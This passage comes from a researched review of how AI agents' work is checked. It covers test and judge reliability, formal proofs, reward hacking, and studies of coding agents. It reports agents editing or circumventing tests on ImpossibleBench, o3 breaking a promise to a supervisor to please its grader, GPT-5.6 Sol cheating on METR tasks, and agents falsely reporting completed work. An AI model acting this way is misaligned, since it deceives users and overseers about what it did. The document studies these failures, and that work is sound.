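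Some tasks are broken because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. Weak tests may help explain why the best scores had reached 80.3% even though about 30% of the tasks were broken, and copying may explain some of it as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

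Program checks work best where the result is a definite state that software can read. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared hand-written checks with human verdicts on 120 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and the two matched on 113. Like τ-bench's test, such checks can still pass an agent that broke a rule on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined simulated retail and airline service, where agents must follow company procedures. GPT-5 reached the correct final state in 79% of retail tasks, but did so while following the procedures in only 58%. For a Mistral model, the rate fell from 68% to 16%. A model judge identified the violations, and people who reviewed all 131 suspect successes confirmed 92% to 95% of its findings.

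### Human reviewers

OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its first audit because a model often failed them, so the audit was unlikely to find tests that pass wrong work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines work that passed. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve SWE-bench projects and gave them 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each change, and they either accepted it or asked for revisions, giving a reason.

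METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

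The adjustment is reasonable but uncertain. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. At 54%, the model in the example would score 63% instead of 50%. The maintainers may also have been stricter than usual because the changes were years old, or more lenient because METR told them that the changes had passed tests and asked them to overlook the lack of new tests.

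A rejected change may still have fixed the fault. The maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to fix it or broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only wants the fault fixed might accept the second kind, but someone who has to maintain the code for years has good reason to expect more, and an experienced programmer would know that without being told. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections.

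METR's and OpenAI's findings on wrongly rejected work are compatible, though they appear to conflict. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one. But problems with flawed tests are often difficult too, so a model can fail them because its fix is wrong. METR also didn't choose the 31 changes at random, and its three projects didn't include pylint or SymPy. Its sample is too small to show that wrongful rejections are rare across the benchmark.

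Estimates of what models can do depend heavily on the choice of checker. METR calculated a 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes using the test results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. The exact values are uncertain because most SWE-bench problems take a similar amount of time, but METR considers the degree to which the tests overstate the time horizon its firmest result from this calculation.

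How much reviewers agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked work from their own occupation without knowing who had produced it, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two people's scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7% of cases. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), agreement was 99.8% among experts who graded professional documents. But those experts had a list of narrow criteria, each stating the value or property to look for, and whoever wrote the list had already made the harder decisions about what counted as good work. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving the task and writing the criteria.

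Reviewing work without such a list is also slow. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average. *CHIA* (2026), which used agents to repair faults in a hardware-design tool, reports that a graduate student new to the tool needed an hour to review each repair and another ten minutes to prepare it for submission.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-generated pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, received no review. Other AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that when maintainers marked a pull request as worthless AI output, they usually closed it without comment or review. A closed pull request is therefore weak evidence that the code was wrong, and an approved one may not have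 been read by a human.

### Model judges

A model judge can read a long document in minutes and apply the same rubric to thousands of documents. The simplest kind receives the task, the agent's output and the rubric as text. Singh and colleagues built a more capable judge around GPT-6 Luna. Their judge is an agent that looks at a document's rendered pages and runs code to check what they don't show, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet.

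On 50 tasks, its verdicts on single criteria matched those of human experts 96.2% of the time. Agreement can look impressive merely because most work passes, so researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes work. If experts accept 90% of criteria, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. The MKA judge had a kappa of 0.91, which is very high.

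Even a small disagreement rate adds up over a long rubric. MKA tasks have 71 criteria on average. At 96.2% agreement, a judge and an expert would differ on two or three criteria per task, and if the differences were independent, they would agree on every criterion in only about 6% of tasks. These differences have little effect on MKA scores, which measure the weighted share of criteria met, but they would matter a great deal in a benchmark like ShellBench, where one unmet criterion fails the attempt.

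The false acceptance rate varies far more than overall agreement does. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared a judge with people on 80 tasks that required several desktop programs. *TeamBench* (2026) compared one agent's verdicts on other agents' work with those of a grading program. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested two established judges of web tasks, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and a new one, the Universal Verifier. The table shows these results alongside those for two judges from earlier sections.

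| Judge | What it judged | Wrong work it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whole tasks in desktop programs | 0 of 60 |
| Universal Verifier | Whole web tasks | 1–8% |
| Benchek and colleagues | Single accounting criteria | 3% |
| Koc and colleagues | Single criteria in everyday tasks | 16% |
| WebJudge | Whole web tasks | at least 22% |
| WebVoyager | Whole web tasks | at least 45% |
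| *TeamBench* | Whole tasks by other agents | 49.4% |

The true rate behind the zero in the first row could be as high as about 5%. That judge was strict partly because a run had to meet every item on its rubric to pass. It failed five of the 20 tasks that people had passed. The verifiers in TeamBench were too lenient. They rejected only 6.6% of valid work, and the paper describes them as passing work by default. If 70% of the agents' work were right, work that such a verifier approved would have only about an 82% chance of being right.

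Rosset and colleagues explain some of this variation. A judge that writes its rubric while looking at the agent's run tends to choose criteria that suit what the agent did, so their Universal Verifier writes the rubric from the task alone. Rubrics written by models also contained requirements that nobody had stated, which made judges too harsh. When a run consists of hundreds of screenshots, a judge that receives only the last few may not get the decisive one, and a judge that receives them all can overlook it. The Universal Verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them precedence over the agent's own account. In a separate pass, it looks for things the user never requested, such as a warranty added to a purchase. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the gain in agreement to better rubrics.

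A judge is least useful when it misses the same things as the agent. According to Singh and colleagues, agents often convert documents to plain text before reading them, which loses anything that appeared only in a drawing or a scan. A judge that did the same would approve the result. Advani found a similar overlap in judges of AppWorld runs. In one comparison every run had failed, but the judges were less likely to recognise this when the agent had recorded a success. They also treated long, complicated sequences of calls as evidence of completion, even if no call had changed anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse as a judge in this comparison when it was given the task description and a checklist.

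Some errors, such as an amount that changes between a customer's request and the final order, also appear only when a reader compares several turns of a conversation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) separates these from defects visible in a single turn when it compares model judges with human reviewers on agents that carry out transactions for real customers. The paper argues that evaluators should use a judge's miss rate to correct the reported quality. If a judge catches one defect in five, as in the title, and flags 4% of conversations without false alarms, the real defect rate is about 20%. The correction requires a sample that people have checked thoroughly, and it is worth repeating whenever the model or the kind of work changes.

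### Recorded passes that do not hold up

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked again at passes that benchmarks had already recorded. They ran four checks on each one:

- They ran the benchmark's own grading program again on the files the agent had saved.
- They traced the values in the answer back to commands the agent had executed or documents it had read. A correct number that appeared from nowhere counted against the agent.
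- They compared the agent's completion claim with the repeated grading and the saved output.
- They looked at five runs of the same task to see whether the result stayed in the same band, such as pass or fail.

They applied these checks to 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, and to the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, with five models on each. The results below are totals across the models, and one pass can fail several checks.

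| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Repeated grading didn't confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| No clean trace from the work to the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Seriously false completion claim | 7 | 12 |
| Result changed between runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The percentages measure how many passes are good evidence about the agent, which is a stricter standard than whether one result was correct, so 22.6% is not the share of passes that were right. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five fails the stability check, even though those three results were correct. Some tasks also failed the first check only because nobody could run their grading program offline.

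The failures in the first row are the most troubling for anyone who relies on test results. On the full set of 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine recorded passes per model became failures when the researchers regraded the saved files. The grading programs gave identical verdicts in five repetitions, so random variation in grading doesn't explain the change. One possible explanation is that the saved files differed from the ones originally graded.

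Checking whether an answer can be traced to the agent's work is informative but easy to defeat. The answer could not be traced in 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 recorded passes, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5, and people reviewed all the accusations against GPT-5.6 Sol and upheld them. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in honest runs, the check caught 36 of 38 that appeared without any source, but only 2 of 45 that a script had written. It can therefore expose an agent that types in "137 matches" without comparing anything, but would probably miss one that has a script print the same number.

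The stability check gives different results when it is repeated. Under the same settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of repeated runs and on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in a second set. Five runs are too few to settle which tasks an agent can be trusted with. These findings depend fairly little on model judgment, though. Repeated grading and repeated runs alone reject 50 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench.

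### Proofs

To prove a program correct, somebody first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a language model then writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Dafny, that the program meets this specification. Nobody has to trust the author, because the software that checks the proof will reject a faulty step.

This short program sorts a list of numbers by inserting them one at a time into a new list:

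```python
def insert(x, s):
    i = 0
    while i < len(s) and s[i] < x:
        i += 1
    return s[:i] + [x] + s[i:]

def sort(a):
    s = []
    for x in a:
        s = insert(x, s)
    return s
```

The specification has two parts. For an input list a and an output list s of length n,

$$s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n \quad\text{and}\quad \text{count}(x, s) = \text{count}(x, a)\ \text{for every } x.$$

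The output must be in order and contain each number exactly as often as the input does. The proof follows the program's steps. The new list starts empty, so it is in order. Suppose it is still in order after some number of insertions. The function places the next number, x, just before the first item that isn't smaller than x, so everything to its left is smaller and everything to its right is at least as large. The list is therefore still in order, and the only change to its contents is one added x. This is true of every insertion, so the finished list meets both requirements for any input.

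The proof guarantees only the two stated properties. If the second were left out, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification, because an empty list is in order. If the output had to contain the same values as the input, but not the same number of times, a program that deletes repeated values would pass. The wholesaler would then lose one of two genuine bills for €4,200, even though the program had been proven to meet its specification. If the specification compares dates as text, a program proven to meet it will always put 10 September before 9 September.

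Writing proofs uncovers errors that tests miss. In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that the sorting routine in Java's standard library, which had been used worldwide for years, was correct, and discovered that it could crash on certain large lists. But somebody has to read the specification carefully, especially if the agent that wrote the program also wrote the specification. They must also trust the software that checks the proof, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the computer that runs them.

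A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 is sometimes taken to mean that proving programs correct is hopeless. Write φ_e for the function that program e computes, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program may run forever on them. Let C be any set of computable functions of this kind that includes at least one of them but not all. Rice's theorem then states that

$$\{\,e : \varphi_e \in C\,\}\ \text{is undecidable}.$$

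In other words, no algorithm can take any program whatever, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the function it computes belongs to C.

For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts all lists. Given any program M and an input, we can write a new program that first runs M on that input, then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts all lists if M eventually stops, and never returns anything if M runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether every program sorts all lists could therefore also decide whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

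The theorem rules out a single method that always gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs for particular programs, such as the one above for insertion. Software can always check a finished proof by going through its steps. A verification tool can also answer "don't know", and a company can use only programs that come with a proof. It will then reject some correct programs, but it won't accept a program that violates the specification, provided the proof checker works.

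A formal specification could cover part of the wholesaler's reconciliation. It would require that every invoice appear among either the matches or the exceptions, that the amounts in each match be equal, and that no payment settle two invoices. A match between a €4,200 payment and the wrong €4,200 invoice would still meet these requirements. For a single month, a short program can check them directly on the agent's spreadsheet, so no proof is needed.

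### Whether checking is easier than doing

Optimists about delegation often argue that checking work is easier than doing it, and for some tasks it is far easier. Suppose an agent has to find which of 140 invoices a customer's single payment covers. There are 2¹⁴⁰ possible selections (about 10⁴²), too many to try, but adding up a proposed selection takes seconds. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a short piece of evidence lets anyone confirm a "yes" answer quickly. Nobody knows whether all such problems can also be solved quickly.

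The argument fails for many claims that matter to a user. If an agent reports that a delivery was billed twice, the manager can confirm it by looking at the two invoices, but to confirm a report that there are no other double billings, somebody has to repeat the search. The same is generally true of reports that something is complete or that nothing is wrong. Sampling doesn't solve the problem when errors are rare. If one of 140 matches is wrong, a bookkeeper who checks ten at random has a 7% chance of finding it, and would have to check 133 for a 95% chance.

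Knowing how to do a task doesn't make an agent good at checking it, as TeamBench's verifiers show, and a person may need to learn a lot about a task before they can judge the result. The student in the CHIA project spent most of an hour understanding each repair, presumably because the tool was unfamiliar. Checking takes little work when the result comes with evidence that a program or a person can inspect on its own. The table lists kinds of task roughly in order of how much work they take to check.

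| Task | Cheapest useful check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem, or write a program with a formal specification and proof | Proof checker | Whether the statement is what the user wanted |
| Stay within a word limit, or find invoices that add up to a payment | Short program | Whether the text is true, or the payment was for those invoices |
| Issue a refund or change a booking | Comparison of the record with the request | Whether the agent followed the rules on the way |
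| Repair a reported fault in a program | Tests, then a maintainer's review | Cases that neither considered |
| Write a report from many documents | A reader with a rubric who opens the cited sources | What the report left out |
| Find every duplicate bill or security flaw | A second, independent search | Whatever both searches missed |
| Recommend a business strategy | Experts' opinions, or waiting for the outcome | Whether another choice would have been better |

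Reconciling invoices belongs in several rows. A program can confirm that the amounts in 137 matches agree and that no payment appears twice. A bookkeeper can look into the three exceptions in a few minutes. Since each invoice carries a delivery number, a program can also search all 140 for repeats, so one of the laborious checks takes little work. But if the supplier gave the same delivery a new number on the second bill, only somebody who knew what had arrived at the warehouse could catch the duplicate.

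## What models learn when a checker can be satisfied without the work

Developers also use tests and model judges to train models. If one of these checkers passes work that an agent didn't do, training makes the agent more likely to skip the work next time.

### Attempt, check, reinforce

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards repeats three stages. The model attempts a task several times. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text and tool calls in the better-rewarded attempts more probable and those in the others less probable. Smyth and colleagues point out that an agent often receives a single reward for an attempt with many steps. If an attempt containing the sentence "I checked all 140 invoices" passes, that sentence therefore becomes more probable, whether or not it is true.

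Suppose a developer trains the wholesaler's agent on past months with the checker from the earlier example, which passes 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. The agent can compare the invoices with the payments, or it can take a shortcut and fill in a tidy spreadsheet without comparing anything. The shortcut always gives a wrong result. To discourage long attempts, the developer deducts 0.10 from the reward when the agent does the comparison and 0.01 when it takes the shortcut.

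| | Easier months | Harder months |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that come out right | 60% | 10% |
| Comparisons that pass the checker | 65% | 27.5% |
| Average reward for comparing | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| Average reward for the shortcut | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In easier months, training favours the comparison. In harder months, it favours the shortcut, even though the shortcut never produces a correct reconciliation. Let r be the chance that real work comes out right, a the share of right results that pass, f the false acceptance rate and s the cost that the shortcut saves. Real work passes at a rate of ra + (1 − r)f and the shortcut at a rate of f, so the shortcut earns more when

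$$s > r(a - f).$$

For the harder months, 0.09 is greater than 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. As r approaches zero, almost any saving is enough. If f were zero, the checker would never pass unfinished work, so the agent would gain nothing by making it look finished.

The example overstates the checker's reliability, because the 20% false acceptance rate is an average over all kinds of wrong results, and training tends to produce the kind that passes most often. If one style of invented spreadsheet passed 90% of the time, it would receive a higher reward than doing the comparison, even in easier months and without any deduction for length. The false acceptance rate after training can therefore be much higher than the rate measured before it.

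When a model satisfies a checker without doing the work, researchers call it reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines it as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't what the developer intended. It can arise wherever training uses a substitute for the real aim, such as user ratings in place of helpfulness or passed tests in place of working code.

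### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

Reward hacking is hard to count because a shortcut can pass the same check as real work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using programming tasks that correct work cannot pass. The researchers took 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter exercises from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and had a model alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In one exercise, a program has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A second version of each problem adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers kept an alteration only if both the project's real fix and the unchanged code failed the resulting tests.

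The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0%. On the SWE-bench problems with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76%. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. On the short exercises with one altered test, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

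Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that passed the tests but didn't follow the description. The 76% figure may overstate how often GPT-5 knowingly took a shortcut. In ordinary software projects, tests often contain requirements that are missing from the description, as the audits of SWE-bench found, so a model might treat the test as the better guide. That explanation is weaker for tests that contradict each other.

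Agents took shortcuts more often when the original problem was easy. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that cheating was most common on its hardest tasks, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Honest work couldn't pass any of the altered problems, so r was zero for all of them, and an agent may find a shortcut more easily in code it understands. On METR's tasks, honest success was possible but became less likely as the tasks got harder.

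### When the grader and the developer want different things

Passing an impossible test doesn't show why a model took the shortcut. The model may have learned to aim for whatever earns a reward. Such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what the user wants, as long as that is what the grader (the checker used in training) rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, separated these two aims by changing what models had learned about their grader.

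The researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders demanded that the task be finished at all costs. Every copy then received the same programming task, in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

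| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Carelessness can't explain the late version's behavior, because that version kept the promise 91% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The result replicated on a task where an agent has an incentive to falsify a report. However, neither version had received safety training, so 87% isn't an estimate of how often a released model would break a promise.

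Højmark and colleagues ran a broader test using morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts between other authorities. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

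To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leaders and one to please users, then tested whether the measurement identified the right authority for each. It did for the first two. The model trained to please users still favored the grader slightly on three of the four main sets, perhaps because its base model, gpt-oss-120b, already favored the grader. The size of any one result is therefore less reliable than the change between versions of the same model.

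Two models trained to reward hack, meaning to satisfy tests without doing the work, also became more inclined to follow the grader's preferences generally. In a test of one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### Whether the habit spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also behave badly in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025. According to Smyth and colleagues, models that learned to reward hack during Anthropic's real programming training became broadly misaligned, meaning that they also acted against their developers' intentions on unrelated tasks. Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the bad behavior from tests that resembled a chat, but not from tests in which the model acted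 as an agent.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread in a simple, openly available training environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment, while environments that made the shortcut harder to take reduced it. Inoculation prompting, in which the training request permits the shortcut, also reduced it. Similarly, in *Emergent Misalignment*, training on insecure code did no wider harm when the request gave a legitimate reason for the code. Both results seem to have the same explanation, which is that doing something the user has allowed doesn't teach the model to defy the user.

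*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether invented documents could protect a model from misalignment by changing its beliefs about reward hacking beforehand. Behavioral tests suggested the model had absorbed the new belief, but misalignment still increased.

Reward hacking doesn't always spread to other bad behavior. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned through reinforcement learning to reward hack often, but showed essentially no undesired behavior on tests of character, or on any test without a clear or guessable reward. The difference may come from how the models learned the shortcuts, but this is unsettled. For a user who delegates tasks, the difference matters less than it might seem, because even these models kept cheating on tasks similar to those in training.

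### The argument about apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues more broadly that released models have a fairly general tendency to appear successful, and that the apparent quality of their outputs is improving faster than the actual quality. He suspects that developers cause this by using graders that reward convincing results on tasks where quality is hard to check. He describes the tendency as a jumble of habits that did well in training, and doesn't think the models pursue a coherent hidden goal or intend sabotage.

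Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Once, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, and didn't add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the leftover functions as an "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with older code. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

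Other evidence fits his argument. In their file reviews, Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports by models from several companies, and the late version of o3 changed its behavior to suit the grader. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain why a model doesn't report an omission that it can identify when asked.

But the argument depends on a cause that nobody has directly tested in these released models. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell a lack of ability from a bad tendency, and that his long, unattended and hard-to-check projects aren't typical. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mainly to its larger context window. This suggests some of the earlier failures came from running short of context. The models that cheated without broader misalignment are also evidence that the tendency may be limited to tasks similar to those on which a model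 learned it.

Smyth and colleagues offer an explanation that applies even if graders make no mistakes. If training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, doing the work and claiming to have done it always occur together in training. The difference appears only later, on a tedious task where claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it. Better graders would fix the problem Greenblatt describes, but here the developer would also need training tasks in which some agents claim more than they did.

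Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that the behavior he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. But he thinks it is very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

### One model, three time horizons

Shortcuts also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts.

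| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks, and the longest take a person about a day. The figure of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, therefore comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the longest tasks. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

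METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right rule for a user, because a result obtained by forbidden means isn't what the user asked for. But 11.3 hours may understate what the model could do if it had no shortcut, because it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as successes assumes it would have completed all of them. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other test results and the general trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

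METR believes that the wording of the task and the instructions in the harness can also change how often a model cheats, so a developer might reduce cheating by changing them.

### What the remedies changed

Zhong and colleagues tested several changes that require no further training. Their strictest instructions told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape its code around the tests. They also let the agent end a task by flagging it for a person. The table shows how often agents passed problems with contradictory tests before and after each change.

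| Change | Problems | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short exercises | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Clear instructions nearly solved the problem for GPT-5 on short exercises but helped only modestly on realistic software tasks. Giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task helped much more on the realistic tasks, but the same option had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Both models date from 2025, so the effect sizes may be out of date. Greenblatt reads Anthropic's own tests as showing that the newer Claude Mythos Preview still took shortcuts in about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to.

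Hiding the tests reduced successful shortcuts almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests avoided most of that loss, though some shortcuts remained. A model judge that read the agent's log caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts on the short exercises but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench problems. A developer who used that judge to decide rewards on realistic projects would still reward many shortcuts.

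In a more laborious remedy, Greenblatt had agents work through a checklist before stopping, and had separate agents review the result and assign any missing work. This mostly solved the problem of unfinished tasks, but it made the work slower and more bloated, and persuasive reports still misled some of the reviewing agents. With Opus 4.6, the most thorough checklist did more harm than good.

Developers can also reward an agent for honestly reporting that it could not complete a task. Suppose this report earns 0.3 in the harder months of the invoice example. That is more than the shortcut's 0.19, but also more than the comparison's 0.175, so the agent would learn to give up on months that it could sometimes reconcile. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the report only on tasks known to be impossible.

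After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI took a similar approach, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, who describe this change, the company blamed the false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In the file reviews, three GPT-5.6 models released after the change still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and gave misleading reports in 93.6% of them. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, since nobody tested the same models without it. The reviews were also possible to finish, so a model could have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

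In OpenAI's work on "confessions", the model gives its answer and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The account is graded separately and only on its honesty, so admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the task. But someone or something still has to judge whether the account is honest, and a judge with a high false acceptance rate would also reward dishonest accounts.

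Developers can use the harness's record to make that judgment for claims about which files an agent opened. Smyth and colleagues note that a grader can inspect a whole log and still return only one score, so developers have to decide separately what evidence the grader gets and which parts of the work it rewards. A developer could deduct reward for every file the agent falsely claims to have read.

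If training reduces the number of detected shortcuts, the model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may now take only those that nobody detects. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, but says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues raise the related concern that training against bad behavior may only teach a model what the grader rewards in that setting. Developers can test for this by keeping some checks out of training. If shortcuts become rarer under the checks used in training but not under the others, the model has probably learned to satisfy those checks without doing the work.

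## What happens to work delegated in real use

Nobody grades most of the work that users delegate, so researchers have to judge the results from the traces it leaves, such as conversations, accepted code, published software and complaints. Most of this evidence comes from programming, because many programmers keep their work and their conversations with agents where others can read them.

### Conversations in which a developer objected

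In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. About 14,800 came from developers who had used a tool called SpecStory to export their conversations and had put the files in public GitHub projects. The rest came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to automatic logging. The sample therefore over-represents early adopters with public projects and includes little work done inside companies.

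A language model, GPT-5.4, searched the sessions for points where the developer corrected or rejected what the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of these findings because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. An episode could belong to several categories. In 38.3% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27.0% it had misread the request, and in 22.6% it had misreported its own work. Only 17.8% involved faulty code, but this category is probably undercounted because developers often fix small coding errors without mentioning them.

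In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did no damage to the system. Few conversations show whether anyone solved the problem. Of the 1,504 episodes that do, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.5% and corrected itself in 3.0%. Agents may catch their own mistakes more often than this, because a mistake corrected before the developer sees it usually leaves no objection for the researchers to count.

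Tang and colleagues found little evidence that agents misreport their work more often than they used to. Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes over time, but episodes became less frequent per message, so the rate of misreporting per message may still have fallen. The increase in share was also not statistically significant when they analysed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately.

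### False reports that agents admitted

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the misreporting. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own record contradicts it or doesn't support it. They started with the episodes that Tang and colleagues labelled as misreporting and kept SWE-chat cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They were able to determine what was wrong with 339 of these claims.

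| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated what the work had achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misstated a quantity, an action or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or information to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

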